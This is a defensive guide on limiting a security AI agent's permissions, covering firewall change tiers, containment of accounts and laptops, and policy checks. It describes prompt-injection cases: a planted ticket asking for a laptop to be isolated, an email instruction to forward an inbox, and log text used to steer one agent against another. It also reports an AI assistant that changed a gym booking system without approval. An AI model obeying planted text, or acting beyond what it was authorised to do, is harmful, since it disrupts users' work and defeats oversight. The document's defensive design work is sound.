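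Simulation is much worse at finding wrong openings. If no visitor has ever tried to reach the order system, replaying old traffic will show no difference when the agent moves rule 3 above rule 2. A reachability check finds such openings because it uses the rules, rather than past traffic, to compute which sources could reach which destinations.

The company then needs a short list of conditions that must stay true, such as that administrators can reach the firewall manager and guests can't reach the order system. The policy decision point should check each change against the list itself and refuse any change that breaks a condition. It shouldn't accept the agent's statement that the change passed.

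Both checks rely on the equipment working as its makers intended. They probably wouldn't have found the old bug at Cloudflare or the incompatible routers. They could also have missed the Optus fault, because emergency calls behaved differently from ordinary ones when the gateway closed.

### Apply it to a small part, and undo it unless it works

To limit the damage from faults that the checks miss, the company can change one firewall, test the result and continue to the others only if the tests pass. Cloudflare already released new software this way, but it sent many settings changes to the whole network at once. After the two outages, it built a system that introduces them gradually, monitors the effect and reverses them automatically if something fails. Cloudflare (2026) says that this and its other improvements would have prevented both outages.

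Making changes gradually slows the response to an attack. Cloudflare had valued its instant updates because they let it respond quickly to new threats. For a temporary block, the invented company can avoid most of this delay by starting with the firewall where the suspicious traffic is arriving. Changes that aren't urgent can run on one firewall for a full working day before the company applies them to the others.

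The tests should use the services that people depend on. A program could place a test order, sign in from a laptop and connect to the firewall manager from an administrator's machine. The company should separately test important connections that are rarely used, such as the fire alarm's, because overall traffic can look normal even when they fail.

Many firewalls and routers can also undo a change automatically. The device applies the new rules and starts a timer, perhaps for ten minutes. It restores the old rules unless it receives a confirmation before the time runs out. This is particularly useful for lockouts, because an administrator who can no longer connect only has to wait.

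If a person had to confirm changes made at night, a ten-minute timer would usually run out before anyone responded, and would reverse nearly all of them. If the agent confirmed its own changes, the timer would protect against lockouts but little else. The company should let the test program confirm a change when all its tests pass, and notify a person whether or not they pass.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested automatic undo with AI agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Separate agents detect, diagnose and try to repair each fault. If a repair leaves the system worse than before, the software undoes it and the agents can try something else. On two sets of test problems, the agents succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents. Undo therefore seems to make agents more effective as well as safer, because a failed attempt no longer adds to the original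 fault.

These were test systems, though. On a live firewall, going back to the old rules would erase administrators' newer changes, so the software should prevent other edits until the timer ends. Closing a wrong opening after ten minutes also doesn't recover data that somebody copied in the meantime. Automatic undo is therefore a good reason to relax the limits on blocking traffic, but a poor reason to relax them on allowing it.

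The administrators also need access that doesn't depend on the firewall. During the November outage, many of Cloudflare's customers couldn't sign in to manage their settings because the sign-in check relied on the failed network. Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important internal services and held a drill with more than 200 staff. At the invented company, a separate connection to each firewall and a practice session twice a year would probably be enough.

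### Let temporary blocks expire

A block on an outside address should expire automatically, because attackers change addresses and the old one may later belong to a customer. The provisional limit of one hour is too short at night, because the block would typically expire half an hour before anyone responded, and the attacker could continue.

The company could let the agent renew a block three times if the address is still trying to connect. That gives a person four hours to decide whether to keep it. Without a limit on renewals, the agent could turn a temporary block into a permanent one that nobody had approved.

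The agent also needs a limit on how many blocks it can have in place at once, perhaps 20. A large attack may come from thousands of addresses, and blocking them one at a time would achieve little while raising the risk of cutting off customers. When it reaches the limit, the agent should keep the existing blocks and call the person on duty. Depending on the firewall, a new block may leave existing connections open, so the agent should check whether the suspicious traffic has stopped.

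### Rules that nobody has used for 90 days

Firewalls accumulate old rules because people add them for a project and forget to remove them. Each unused rule that allows traffic is a possible way in. In Zeltser's *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, a framework for recording what security agents may do, the agent looks once a month for rules that no traffic has matched in 90 days and turns them off without asking. Anyone on the team can turn a rule back on if it is needed. An engineer later approves each permanent deletion.

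The permission lasts six months, and the head of network security is responsible for it. If the clean-up causes an outage, the agent will need approval even to turn rules off. After six months without outages or wrong deletions, it could become eligible to delete rules within set limits without approval for each one.

The two steps suit the company well, but 90 days is too short for some rules. Suppose auditors connect to the accounting server every January. In June, the agent finds that nobody has used their rule for months and turns it off. An engineer sees no complaints and approves the deletion in July. The following January, the auditors can't connect, and nobody remembers what the rule contained. The company should keep disabled rules for 13 months before deleting them, so that if an annual task fails, the rule it needs can still be turned back on.

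For the same reason, six months without an outage is weak evidence that the agent can delete rules safely. The company would also gain little by letting it delete them. A rule that is already off isn't letting anyone in, so the deletion can wait for an engineer.

The agent should turn off only rules that allow traffic, and ask a person about the rest. Rule 2 in the example blocks traffic, and it may go unmatched for 90 days because no visitor has tried to reach the order system. If the agent turned it off, rule 3 would let visitors in. The agent should also check when the firewall last reset its counters, because after a restart every rule may appear unused.

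The company should also cap how many rules the agent may turn off. If the agent turned off 40 rules in one night and an application failed, staff would have 40 possible causes to check. If it turned off five a week, during working hours, they could find the right one quickly. Clean-up software can also fail itself. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it had another outage in February 2026 after a change that was part of its programme to make the network safer. The change was meant to automate the removal of customers' address ranges, which staff had been doing by hand.

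### Tiers for the company

| Change | Limits | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | One hour, with three renewals; 20 blocks at once; no protected addresses | 2 |
| Block a range of addresses, or one address for longer | A stated end date | 3 |
| Block traffic inside the network | One source, destination and port; simulation first | 3 |
| Allow traffic, or change the order of rules | Reachability check; new openings end after 30 days unless a person renews them | 3 |
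| Turn off an unused rule that allows traffic | Unused for 90 days; five a week; working hours; one firewall first | 2 |
| Turn off a rule that blocks traffic | Reachability check | 3 |
| Delete a rule | Already off for 13 months | 3 |
| Change routes between parts of the network | None | 4 |
| Change default deny, the factory's protection, the protected list or access to the firewall manager | None | 4 |

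Routing is in tier 4 because a wrong route can disconnect a whole site or send traffic around the firewall. The company also rarely changes its routes, so the agent would save little time. The last row includes the agent's own access because an agent that could edit rule 1 could give itself an unapproved path to the firewall manager or remove the administrators' path.

The tier 2 limits apply only to changes the agent makes through the firewall manager. If the agent had an administrator's password for even one firewall, it could sign in to that firewall directly and bypass the limits. The company should not give the agent any such password, and should have the firewall manager report any rule that appears on a firewall without a matching request.

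## Set limits for isolating machines and disabling accounts

Blocking an address at the firewall does little against an attacker who has an employee's password and can sign in from another address. To stop that attacker, the agent has to act on the account or the machine, and a mistake with either can keep someone from working. The company has provisionally let its agent disable one ordinary account or isolate one laptop without approval, though a milder response is sometimes enough.

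### From watching an account to deleting it

When an employee signs in, the directory gives their device a token that lets them keep working without typing the password again. An attacker may have the password, the token or both, and the right response depends on which they have. The times in this table start when somebody notices the mistake.

| Response | What it stops | What it breaks | Time to undo |
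|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | Nothing, but it gathers evidence | Nothing | None |
| Demand a fresh login with a second proof, such as a code from a phone | An attacker without the phone | A minute of the employee's time | None |
| End all sessions | Use of a stolen token, though some tokens work for another hour or so | Unsaved work in some applications | A minute or two, by signing in again |
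| Restrict privileges | Misuse of the rights removed | Tasks that need those rights | Minutes, if a record of the old rights exists |
| Reset the password | New logins with the stolen password | Access until the employee gets a new password | Minutes for a person, perhaps hours for a service account |
| Disable the account | All new logins | Email, files and business applications | Minutes |
| Delete the account | All new logins | The same, plus group memberships and perhaps the mailbox | Hours or days, if possible at all |

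Some of these responses work only together. If the agent ends the sessions of an account without a second authentication factor, an attacker with the password can sign in again. If it resets the password but leaves the sessions open, a stolen token may still work. In the 02:10 case, the program on the laptop may have stolen both the password and a token, so the agent should disable the account and end its sessions. The laptop's owner is probably asleep, so disabling the account by mistake would disrupt very little work before morning.

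During working hours, disabling an account can disrupt work more than isolating a laptop, because borrowing another machine doesn't help the employee. In their worked example, Roy and Singh rate the business impact of disabling a finance analyst's account at 0.30 and of isolating the analyst's workstation at 0.15.

Microsoft's security software, Defender, has an option called "contain user" that falls between restricting and disabling an account. According to Microsoft, protected machines refuse connections from the account, which stays active in the directory. This helps stop an attacker from moving between machines but may not keep them out of the employee's online email.

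### From one blocked connection to a shutdown

There is a similar range of responses for machines. Darktrace, a British security company, sells software that can block one kind of connection, hold a machine to its normal behaviour, block all its traffic or quarantine it. Normal behaviour means the connections the software has learned to expect from that machine or similar ones.

| Response | What it stops | What it breaks | Time to undo |
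|---|---|---|---|
| Block one connection | One known route to the attacker | Anything else that uses that route | Seconds |
| Restrict to normal traffic | Unusual connections | Legitimate new or rare tasks, such as a yearly report | Seconds |
| Isolate | Spread to other machines and control from outside | Everything that needs the network | Seconds, plus time for applications to recover |
| Shut down | Everything running on the machine | Unsaved work and the evidence in memory | Minutes for a laptop, perhaps hours for a server |

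Restricting a server to its normal traffic lets it keep doing its job, but this works less well against an attacker who uses the same tools and routes as the administrators. Isolating the server stops that attacker too, though a program already on it may continue encrypting its files. Security software usually keeps its own connection to an isolated machine open, so staff can release the machine from the console. After a shutdown, someone may have to turn the machine on in person.

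### Accounts and machines that need protection

Two of the company's 12 administrator accounts are emergency-access accounts, which staff use only when nobody can sign in normally. Their passwords are in a safe. Any login to one of these accounts should alert a person at once, but the agent should never change the accounts, because they may be the only way to reverse its mistakes.

The 40 service accounts are dangerous for a different reason. Resetting a password is usually milder than disabling an account, but for a service account it can be worse. Staff can re-enable a disabled account with one command, but after a password reset they have to enter the new password in every program that used the old one, and they may not have a complete list of those programs. A service account also can't respond when asked for a code from a phone.

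The identity servers, which run the user directory, are the riskiest machines to isolate. If the agent isolated them, employees couldn't sign in to most applications, and administrators might be unable to sign in to the security console to release the servers. Isolating factory equipment could trigger its fail-safe and stop a production line. In a hospital, isolating a patient monitor could prevent its alarms from reaching the nurses.

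Exclusion lists keep automatic responses away from targets like these. Defender accepts lists of accounts, groups of devices and network addresses, but Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against exclusions because they weaken protection. The objection is fair because attackers particularly want administrators' accounts. A company can address it by excluding these accounts only from automatic action, so that the agent still watches them and can ask a person to disable one.

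An exclusion may also fail to stop some automated responses. Microsoft's *Configure Defender for Identity automated response exclusions* warns that its list doesn't apply to responses triggered by detections that customers write themselves. The company should therefore also keep a list of protected accounts and machines in the policy decision point, where the agent can't edit it.

### How an attacker can provoke lockouts

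Many directories lock an account for a few minutes after several wrong passwords. Anyone who knows the usernames, which often follow a pattern such as first name and surname, can use this to lock people out. Entering ten wrong passwords for each of the company's 1,548 ordinary accounts would take 15,480 attempts, or 26 minutes at ten attempts a second.

An agent could make this much worse, because the directory's own locks expire but a disabled account stays disabled until somebody re-enables it. If the agent disabled every account with ten failed logins, an attacker could shut out the workforce without guessing any passwords. The attacker could start with the administrators, so that nobody could respond to the real attack.

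The agent should therefore disable an account only if it has evidence that the attacker got in, such as a successful login from an unfamiliar device followed by unusual downloads. Failed logins show only that somebody tried to get in. The same applies to laptops, because anyone can email an employee a file that the endpoint software will detect as malware. If the software blocked the file before it ran, the agent has no reason to isolate the laptop.

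### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Defender already contains attacker-controlled accounts and machines without human approval, through a feature called automatic attack disruption. The feature identifies them by combining signals from devices, accounts, email and applications into one incident. Microsoft builds it from several specialised models and detectors, so it has less freedom than an AI agent that chooses its own steps. New detectors run in an audit mode before general release.

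Microsoft reports a precision of at least 99% for containment, meaning that at most one containment in 100 is wrong. The figure comes from real customer data, but Microsoft collected the data and decided which cases counted as attacks. Precision also doesn't measure how many attacks the software missed.

Microsoft reports that Defender isolated a device at the direct-selling company QNET 128 seconds after the first alert. The decision took 102 seconds, and starting and completing the isolation took the other 26. According to Microsoft's timeline, the malicious file was opened between 08:30 and 09:22, and the first alert came at 09:23. The attacker may have had much longer than 128 seconds to act, though Microsoft found no sign that the attack had spread.

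Cyber Security News describes the feature's response to a larger attack, in which ransomware hit a multinational with about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers in early 2024. In the first wave, Defender responded within two minutes of detecting the threat and kept more than 2,000 devices from being encrypted. The servers ran another company's security software, so the case doesn't show how well Defender would have protected them.

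The invented company should have its agent ask a person before isolating a server. The 99% figure would clear the 88% threshold for isolating the central server at once if it held there, but it covers containment in general, and a factory server may behave differently from the machines it was measured on. Microsoft argues that alerts on critical machines are especially likely to be real, because fewer harmless events happen there, but it limits automatic isolation to workstations, and only for a limited time.

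An early version of Microsoft's automatic attack disruption avoided containing any machine that the network depended on, according to D365 Hub's *Automatic disruption of Ransomware and BEC attacks with Microsoft 365 Defender*. Microsoft later added narrower containment for these machines, intended to block the attack while keeping them running. Blocking only the attacker's connections to an identity server is much safer than isolating the server.

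Microsoft explains that Defender's attack disruption acts without approval even when a device group is set to "Semi - require approval for all folders". Only "no automated response" prevents this, and that setting also turns off automatic investigation for the group. The "semi" option's name sounds like tier 3, so an auditor who saw "require approval" next to the factory's servers could wrongly conclude that a person approves each containment.

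The company should check whether its endpoint software can isolate machines automatically, because requiring the agent to get approval before isolating a server has little value if another product can isolate the same server without it.

### Human confirmation or autonomous action

Darktrace customers can require a person to approve each response or let the product act autonomously. They can also limit autonomous action to certain times, devices or events. Darktrace says many customers start by requiring approval and switch to autonomous action within weeks, though the company benefits if customers use more of its product.

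*How Darktrace Could Have Stopped a Surprise DDoS Incident* (Sosa, 2022) describes a customer that required human confirmation before the software acted. At 06:36 one morning, the software proposed a one-hour block on a device's outgoing connections, but nobody approved it. Malicious programs arrived at 06:59, and staff quarantined the device at 08:54. Sosa, who works for Darktrace, concludes that autonomous action would have prevented the whole infection.

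An hour's block would probably have stopped the 06:59 download, but it would have expired at 07:36, 78 minutes before the customer acted. The attacker could then have made another attempt unless the software had blocked the device again.

That happened in a later case, which Kelly (2026), also of Darktrace, describes in *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook*. Attackers entered a healthcare organisation's network in October 2025. Darktrace automatically blocked some of their connections, but the attack continued after the blocks expired. The attackers copied more than 80 gigabytes to an outside storage service in late December and encrypted data in January.

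Another customer did better because people followed up. *Auto-Color Backdoor* (Finn, 2025) describes an attack on an American chemicals company. Darktrace restricted a device to its normal behaviour for 30 minutes, but the attacker returned about ten hours later and eventually installed malware. Darktrace's analysts then extended the restrictions by 24 hours, and the malware couldn't reach its control server.

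An expiry time limits the harm when the agent contains a machine or account that was not under attack, but it also releases machines that are still under attack. At the invented company, half of the night's requests wait longer than 90 minutes for a person. A laptop should therefore stay isolated until a person releases it, since a mistake affects only one employee. A server needs an expiry time, but the agent should be able to renew a narrow block a few times, calling another person each time.

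Sophos, another security company, has a human response team that normally needs the customer's consent to act. Customers can authorise the team to act without it if Sophos has phoned every listed contact and nobody has acknowledged the threat. The same rule would be sensible for an agent acting on a laptop, but a lack of response is a poor substitute for approval when the machine is a server, because attackers often choose the hours when nobody answers.

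Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), which surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries in late 2025, reports that 70% of security professionals require a person's approval before AI takes corrective action, while 14% let it take some corrective actions alone. Among heads of security, 18% said their AI could act alone, compared with 9% of threat analysts. The two groups may work at different organisations, or some executives may not know how their own tools are set up. Whoever audits the permissions should therefore check the settings directly.

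### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

In April 2025, Microsoft's online user directory, Entra ID, locked out employees at many organisations because it had flagged their passwords as stolen. Administrators suspected a new Microsoft program called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared minutes before the lockouts, according to BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap*.

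Microsoft said that on Friday 18 April it found some users' tokens in its internal logs, which should have held only information about the tokens. It cancelled the tokens as a precaution, and in the process accidentally generated alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked. It had no sign that anyone had misused the tokens.

Cancelling the tokens was a mild and reasonable response, because it only made people sign in again. The damage occurred because Entra treated the resulting alerts as evidence of stolen passwords and blocked the accounts. The company's agent could make a similar mistake if it ended an employee's sessions and then took the burst of new logins as a sign of attack. Software should label the agent's actions in the logs, and the agent should not count their effects as evidence of an attack.

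Microsoft said the alerts went out between 04:00 and 09:00 UTC on Sunday 20 April. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) traces one lockout to 05:01 UTC on Saturday. Its author got back in by resetting the password. Administrators could also restore access by confirming in Entra that a user was safe. Both remedies take only minutes, but somebody has to be available to use them, and this was a holiday weekend. The official service health page showed no Entra problem for the author's organisation.

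Microsoft said the logging problem affected a small percentage of users. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that one organisation lost access to about half a dozen accounts, and that the affected accounts had passwords their owners used nowhere else. An agent that received six such alerts within minutes could have checked for suspicious logins. If it found none, it could have required users to log in again with a second factor and asked a person before disabling anything.

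### Begin with approval, then allow five laptops

The company can require approval at first and give the agent more freedom if it performs well. For the first quarter, an analyst approves each isolation. If a request involves a server or more than five laptops, the incident response lead, who directs the response to serious attacks, must approve it instead. The lead also gets an alert for every isolation, and the help desk can release a laptop within minutes.

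If the isolations in that quarter prove accurate, the agent may isolate up to five laptops per incident without approval, provided the detection is high-confidence. Servers, and any laptop after the fifth, still need approval. After two false isolations in a quarter, the agent would need approval again. Whether one quarter is enough evidence depends partly on how many cases it contained.

Suppose that after this change, the password-stealing program runs on seven laptops and a file server at 02:10. The agent immediately isolates five laptops and requests approval to isolate the other two and the server. Those three machines may stay connected until 03:40, so the agent should first isolate laptops where an administrator has recently signed in, which give the attacker the most access. While it waits for approval, it can also block the other three machines' connections to the attacker's address.

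A per-incident limit is not enough, because the software might record 200 false alerts from one faulty update as 200 separate incidents. The company therefore still needs its overall cap of ten isolated laptops at any one time.

The high-confidence condition is stricter than the cost rule, which would let the agent isolate a laptop whenever an alert had more than a 1.2% chance of being real. Alerts that are right 9% of the time would meet the cost rule, but 10 out of 11 isolations would be false, and the agent would probably lose its permission after two or three isolations. At 99% precision, it would make about 200 isolations before two were false. The confidence rating should come from a detector that the company has tested on its own network, not from the agent.

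The company estimates that two false isolations would cost about $1,000 in total, while waiting for approval during one real attack might allow $20,000 of extra damage. The company may later decide to tolerate more mistakes. During the first quarter, it can reduce the damage from waiting by letting the agent use milder responses without approval, such as ending sessions and blocking single connections.

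### Tiers for the company

The agent can earn permission to disable ordinary accounts in the same way as permission to isolate laptops.

| Action | Limits | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Demand a fresh login or end sessions on an ordinary account | 20 accounts a day | 1 |
| Disable an ordinary account | Evidence of a successful login by an attacker; five per incident and ten at once | 3 for the first quarter, then 2 |
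| Reset an ordinary account's password | Help desk confirms the owner's identity | 3 |
| End an administrator's sessions | One administrator an hour | 2 |
| Restrict or disable an administrator's account | Another administrator approves; one account at a time | 3 |
| Restrict or disable a service account | The application's owner approves | 3 |
| Reset a service account's password | None | 4 |
| Change an emergency-access account, or delete any account | None | 4 |
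| Block a laptop's or server's connection to one outside address | One hour, with three renewals; no protected addresses | 2 |
| Restrict a laptop to normal traffic | Four hours | 2 |
| Isolate a laptop | High-confidence detection; five per incident and ten at once | 3 for the first quarter, then 2 |
| Restrict or isolate a server | Incident response lead approves | 3 |
| Isolate an identity server or factory equipment | None | 4 |
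| Shut down a machine | None | 4 |
| Release a machine or re-enable an account | A person confirms that the threat is over | 3 |

Releasing a machine needs approval because an attacker could plant a note in a ticket saying the investigation is over. Other software can also undo a containment by accident. Microsoft warns that a program that regularly re-enables all active employees' accounts could reopen a disabled one during an attack. Any such program should skip accounts that the agent or the security team has disabled.

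## Set the agent's authorisation and scope

The company now has limits for scanning, firewall changes and containment. Before the agent may act within them, an authorised person has to grant each permission, and software outside the model has to enforce it.

### What an authorisation contains

Each permission needs a written authorisation that an auditor could compare with the agent's logs. After the first quarter of approvals, the authorisation for isolating laptops might look like this.

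| Part | Isolating laptops |
|---|---|
| Granted by | The chief operating officer |
| Purpose | Stop an attack from spreading from an office laptop |
| Action | Isolate a machine through the endpoint software |
| Targets | The 1,500 laptops in the inventory, except any on the protected list |
| Evidence | A high-confidence alert about that laptop |
| Hours | Any |
| Quantity | Five per incident and ten at once, counting every copy of the agent |
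| Forbidden | Isolating servers or factory equipment; releasing a machine |
| At the limit | Ask the incident response lead |
| Who answers for it | The chief operating officer for the permission; the incident response lead for daily supervision |
| Ends | 30 June, unless the chief operating officer renews it |

The chief operating officer is outside the team that runs the agent and is responsible for the work that a mistaken isolation would interrupt. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that policies define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. If nobody is named, the blame will probably fall on whoever was on duty when the agent made a mistake.

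The end date forces someone to review the permission again. The agencies describe a hypothetical purchasing agent whose permissions nobody reviewed after the first day. Other agents gradually came to rely on it, and its access was still just as broad when an attacker compromised it.

Listing what is forbidden guards against permissions that are too broad. The software should already refuse anything that no rule allows, but someone may later write a rule that lets the agent isolate "any machine with malware". If prohibitions take priority over permissions, a ban on isolating the factory's servers will still apply.

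### Why "secure the network" authorises nothing specific

An agent could use an instruction to "secure the network" to justify almost anything. Disconnecting all 1,500 laptops would stop most attacks, and deleting old accounts or scanning a supplier's servers for weaknesses might too. In the six agencies' example, an agent with the goal of maximising a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

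The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discusses a news report of a similar case, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted booking period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the change. The user wanted a place in a class but hadn't approved either step.

Vague requests probably increase agents' unnecessary access to private data. *OverAct* (2026), a benchmark of 720 test episodes, compares the tools an agent calls with the fewest it needs for the request. Based on its explanation of the results, the paper predicts that unnecessary access will increase as requests become less specific. It also predicts that this access will increase as agents get more tools, but more slowly than the number of tools.

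The authorisation should still state the goal as its purpose, so that an auditor can judge whether an isolation that met every limit was a sensible use of the permission. The goal should never permit an action that the other lines don't.

### One permission as a policy rule

The authorisation rule has to cover the target and the circumstances as well as the tool. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a payment tool. If the rule only allows the agent to use the tool, the model can still enter any recipient.

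```
Rule: isolate an office laptop

Allow the containment agent to isolate a machine if
  - the machine is in the laptop inventory
  - the machine is not on the protected list
  - a high-confidence alert names this machine
  - fewer than 5 laptops are in isolation for this incident
  - fewer than 10 laptops are in isolation altogether
  - today is between 1 April and 30 June

Then log the action and notify the incident response lead.
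If only a quantity limit fails, ask the incident response lead.
Otherwise, refuse.
```

A manager can read this rule and object to it, and a programmer can turn each line into a check. The rule omits the purpose because software can't reliably test it.

The alert has to name the machine, or a real alert about one laptop could justify isolating another. *AgentCap* (2026), a research system that issues a separate permit for each tool call, applies a similar idea to payments. It distinguishes between values the user supplied and values from material the agent read. A policy can then allow a payment the user requested but reject one to a recipient planted in a document.

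This rule narrows the agent's choice of tool and target. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that this principle also applies to which tools the agent can see, which of them it can use at the current step, how much data comes back and what a helper agent receives. For example, the containment agent needs confirmation that an isolation succeeded, but not a list of the files on the laptop.

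### An allowed request and a refused one

Suppose the password-stealing program appears on laptop 417 at 02:10 and triggers alert 8812. The agent requests that the endpoint software isolate the laptop, and cites the alert. The request goes to the policy decision point, which identifies the agent from its credentials and ignores anything the agent writes about itself.

The policy decision point finds laptop 417 in the inventory but not on the protected list. It then fetches alert 8812 directly from the endpoint software and confirms that the alert is high-confidence and names laptop 417. No other laptop is isolated for this incident, three are isolated in total, and the date is 12 May. Every condition holds, so the policy decision point passes the request on, logs it and notifies the incident response lead.

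Ten minutes later, the agent reads a support ticket about laptop 22, which belongs to the finance director. According to the ticket, the same program has infected this laptop and the head of security has approved its isolation. The agent requests the isolation, again citing alert 8812. That alert is for laptop 417, so the policy decision point refuses the request, logs the refusal and returns the reason.

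The policy decision point never read the ticket, so a more persuasive one would not have changed its decision. The agent can still report the claim to the security operations centre, where a person can isolate laptop 22 if the claim is true.

To enforce the quantity limits, the policy decision point should reserve a place in the count before it allows a request. Otherwise, if nine laptops are in isolation and two copies of the agent each ask to isolate another at the same moment, both requests may appear to fit. If the policy decision point fails, the agent should lose the ability to act, and staff should use the console to isolate machines.

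It also has to check every request, even if it allowed an identical one a minute ago. The six agencies describe a customer support agent whose software checked permissions only at start-up. An attacker took over a scheduling component and used the old decisions to reach account functions that should have required a new check each time. At the invented company, an agent with stored decisions might keep isolating laptops for hours after somebody withdrew its permission.

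### What NIST has published

The policy decision point can apply the right rule only if it can identify the agent making the request. In the draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to apply existing identity standards to agents. Security agents are one of the project's three possible use cases.

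The project would cover how systems identify an agent, what they authorise it to do, whom it acts for, and how they record its actions and the sources of its data. Much of the paper consists of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. This is also the hardest part of the company's task.

Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the NIST centre in charge, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. Organisations therefore have no finished NIST guide to follow yet.

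NIST's *Back to the Future*, from August 2026, warns against several habits that are older than AI agents: sharing people's credentials with agents, using keys that last for months, granting broad access, running agents under an employee's own account and relying too heavily on human approval.

Filings to a separate NIST consultation mostly agree on the remedies. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds support for unique agent identities, narrow authorisation and withdrawal of access at machine speed. Some of the companies it lists, such as Okta, sell identity products and would benefit if others followed this advice, but the incidents below suggest that it is sound.

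### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

The company should give its agent four identities, one each for investigation, scanning, firewall changes and containment. Someone who hijacks the investigation workflow can then read logs but can't isolate anything. The company can also withdraw the scanner's access without stopping containment, and the logs show which workflow took each action.

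NIST points out that a fixed digital key doesn't prove who is using it, because anyone with a copy can use it. Agents make leaks more likely because they carry keys between many tools, and the keys end up in settings files and logs. The company could issue credentials that expire after five minutes, so a copy found in a log the next day would be useless. Some credentials work only for a program that also holds a matching secret, which protects them even during those five minutes.

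Short credential lifetimes do little to restrain the agent itself, because it can request a new credential whenever the old one expires. Restricting what each credential can do matters more.

The agent's computer should also have default-deny network access. It needs to reach only the language model and a gateway that contains the policy decision point. The gateway holds the credentials for the firewall manager, the directory and the other systems. NIST warns that agents may use forgotten credentials to gain more access. With these restrictions, an agent that finds an administrator's password in an old file has no connection through which to use it.

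None of the four identities should be able to edit the rules, the inventory, the protected list or the counts of isolated laptops. The policy decision point should write the log, and the agent should have no way to change it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a store for agent records. In tests with artificial data, the store detected when entries had been edited, deleted or reordered.

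The same paper argues that software should keep authorisation as a lasting record outside the prompt, instead of inferring it from the conversation. In a long investigation, an analyst may write "go ahead and block it" about one address on Monday. If that sentence is still in the agent's context on Wednesday, the agent may take it as permission to block a different address.

### The confused deputy

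A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights uses to do what they couldn't do directly. Suppose an intern asks the investigation agent when and where their manager signed in last month. The intern has no access to the sign-in logs, but the agent can search them in tier 1. The search is within the agent's limits, so the intern gets the answer.

To prevent this, the policy decision point has to check the rights of both the agent and the person asking, and it should allow only what both may do. The request therefore has to include the intern's identity, which the software should take from the intern's login, not from the text of the message. When an alert starts the agent, nobody is asking, so the written authorisation and its evidence conditions have to be enough on their own.

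In a more serious example, an attacker compromised a minor tool used by the six agencies' purchasing agent, then changed contracts and approved payments through it. The logs looked normal because they recorded everything under the agent's trusted identity. The insider who got a patching agent to delete firewall logs exploited the same weakness.

One agent can also be another's confused deputy. Suppose a planted log entry leads the investigation agent to tell the containment agent to isolate a laptop. If the containment agent's software accepts this as an instruction, an outsider can disconnect machines by planting text in a log. The policy decision point should trace the request back to the investigation agent and refuse it, because that agent has no permission to isolate machines.

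Fatouros and colleagues propose a design in which each task carries a record of who started it, which tools and data it may use and when it expires. A helper agent may receive a narrower version of the record but never a broader one, and software denies any request without the record. The agents also read a profile of the organisation, but the profile cannot grant permissions. Fatouros and colleagues have not validated the design in live use.

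*AgentCap* similarly accepts a helper's call only after tracing the call's permission back to the original permission. The six agencies add that delegated authority should expire and that there should be a record of who granted it to whom.

Under these rules, the investigation agent can still report a real attack by passing the alert's number to the containment agent, which then makes its own request. The policy decision point fetches the alert and checks it as before, so the isolation depends on the endpoint software's evidence, not on what one agent told another.

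Permissions can also combine in ways nobody intended. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for such combinations across all of an organisation's agents before they go live. At the invented company, one identity is allowed to end an administrator's sessions and another is allowed to block an outside address. Together, they could shut out an administrator working from home. The company prevents this by including staff's home connections in the list of addresses the agent may never block, but somebody checking each permission separately might not see why the list matters.

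### How well privilege rules work in tests

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its arguments. The system applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and blocks any call that matches neither.

In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary in the user's workplace chat. One of those emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts the summary.

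The agent couldn't know at the start that it would need the chat tool. Progent therefore has a language model write the first rules from the user's request and propose changes as the agent learns more. A conventional logic program then compares the two sets of rules. If A(P) is the set of all calls that policy P allows, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new rules need approval if they allow any call that the old ones blocked. Approval can come from a person or from a setting that accepts or rejects every request.

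The tests used two sets of simulated tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, which covers banking, workplace chat, travel and office work, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on ASB. The agents still completed about as many of their legitimate tasks.

These results came from a setting that approved every request for broader rules, to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules accounted for most of the reduction in attacks, cutting the success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5% without any later changes. When a person reviewed the first rules and every broader version, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed such a review.

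Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the rules. In the company's case, planted text could still get the agent to block a customer's address, because the rules allow it to block unprotected addresses. Most failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them.

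A bigger problem for security work is that Progent assumes the user's first request is honest. The company's agent often starts from an alert, and an attacker may have supplied some of the alert's text. If a model wrote the first rules from that alert, the attacker could influence them before the agent had done anything. The company should therefore write its rules in advance and let only people broaden them. Progent supports such fixed rules, which take priority over any the model writes.

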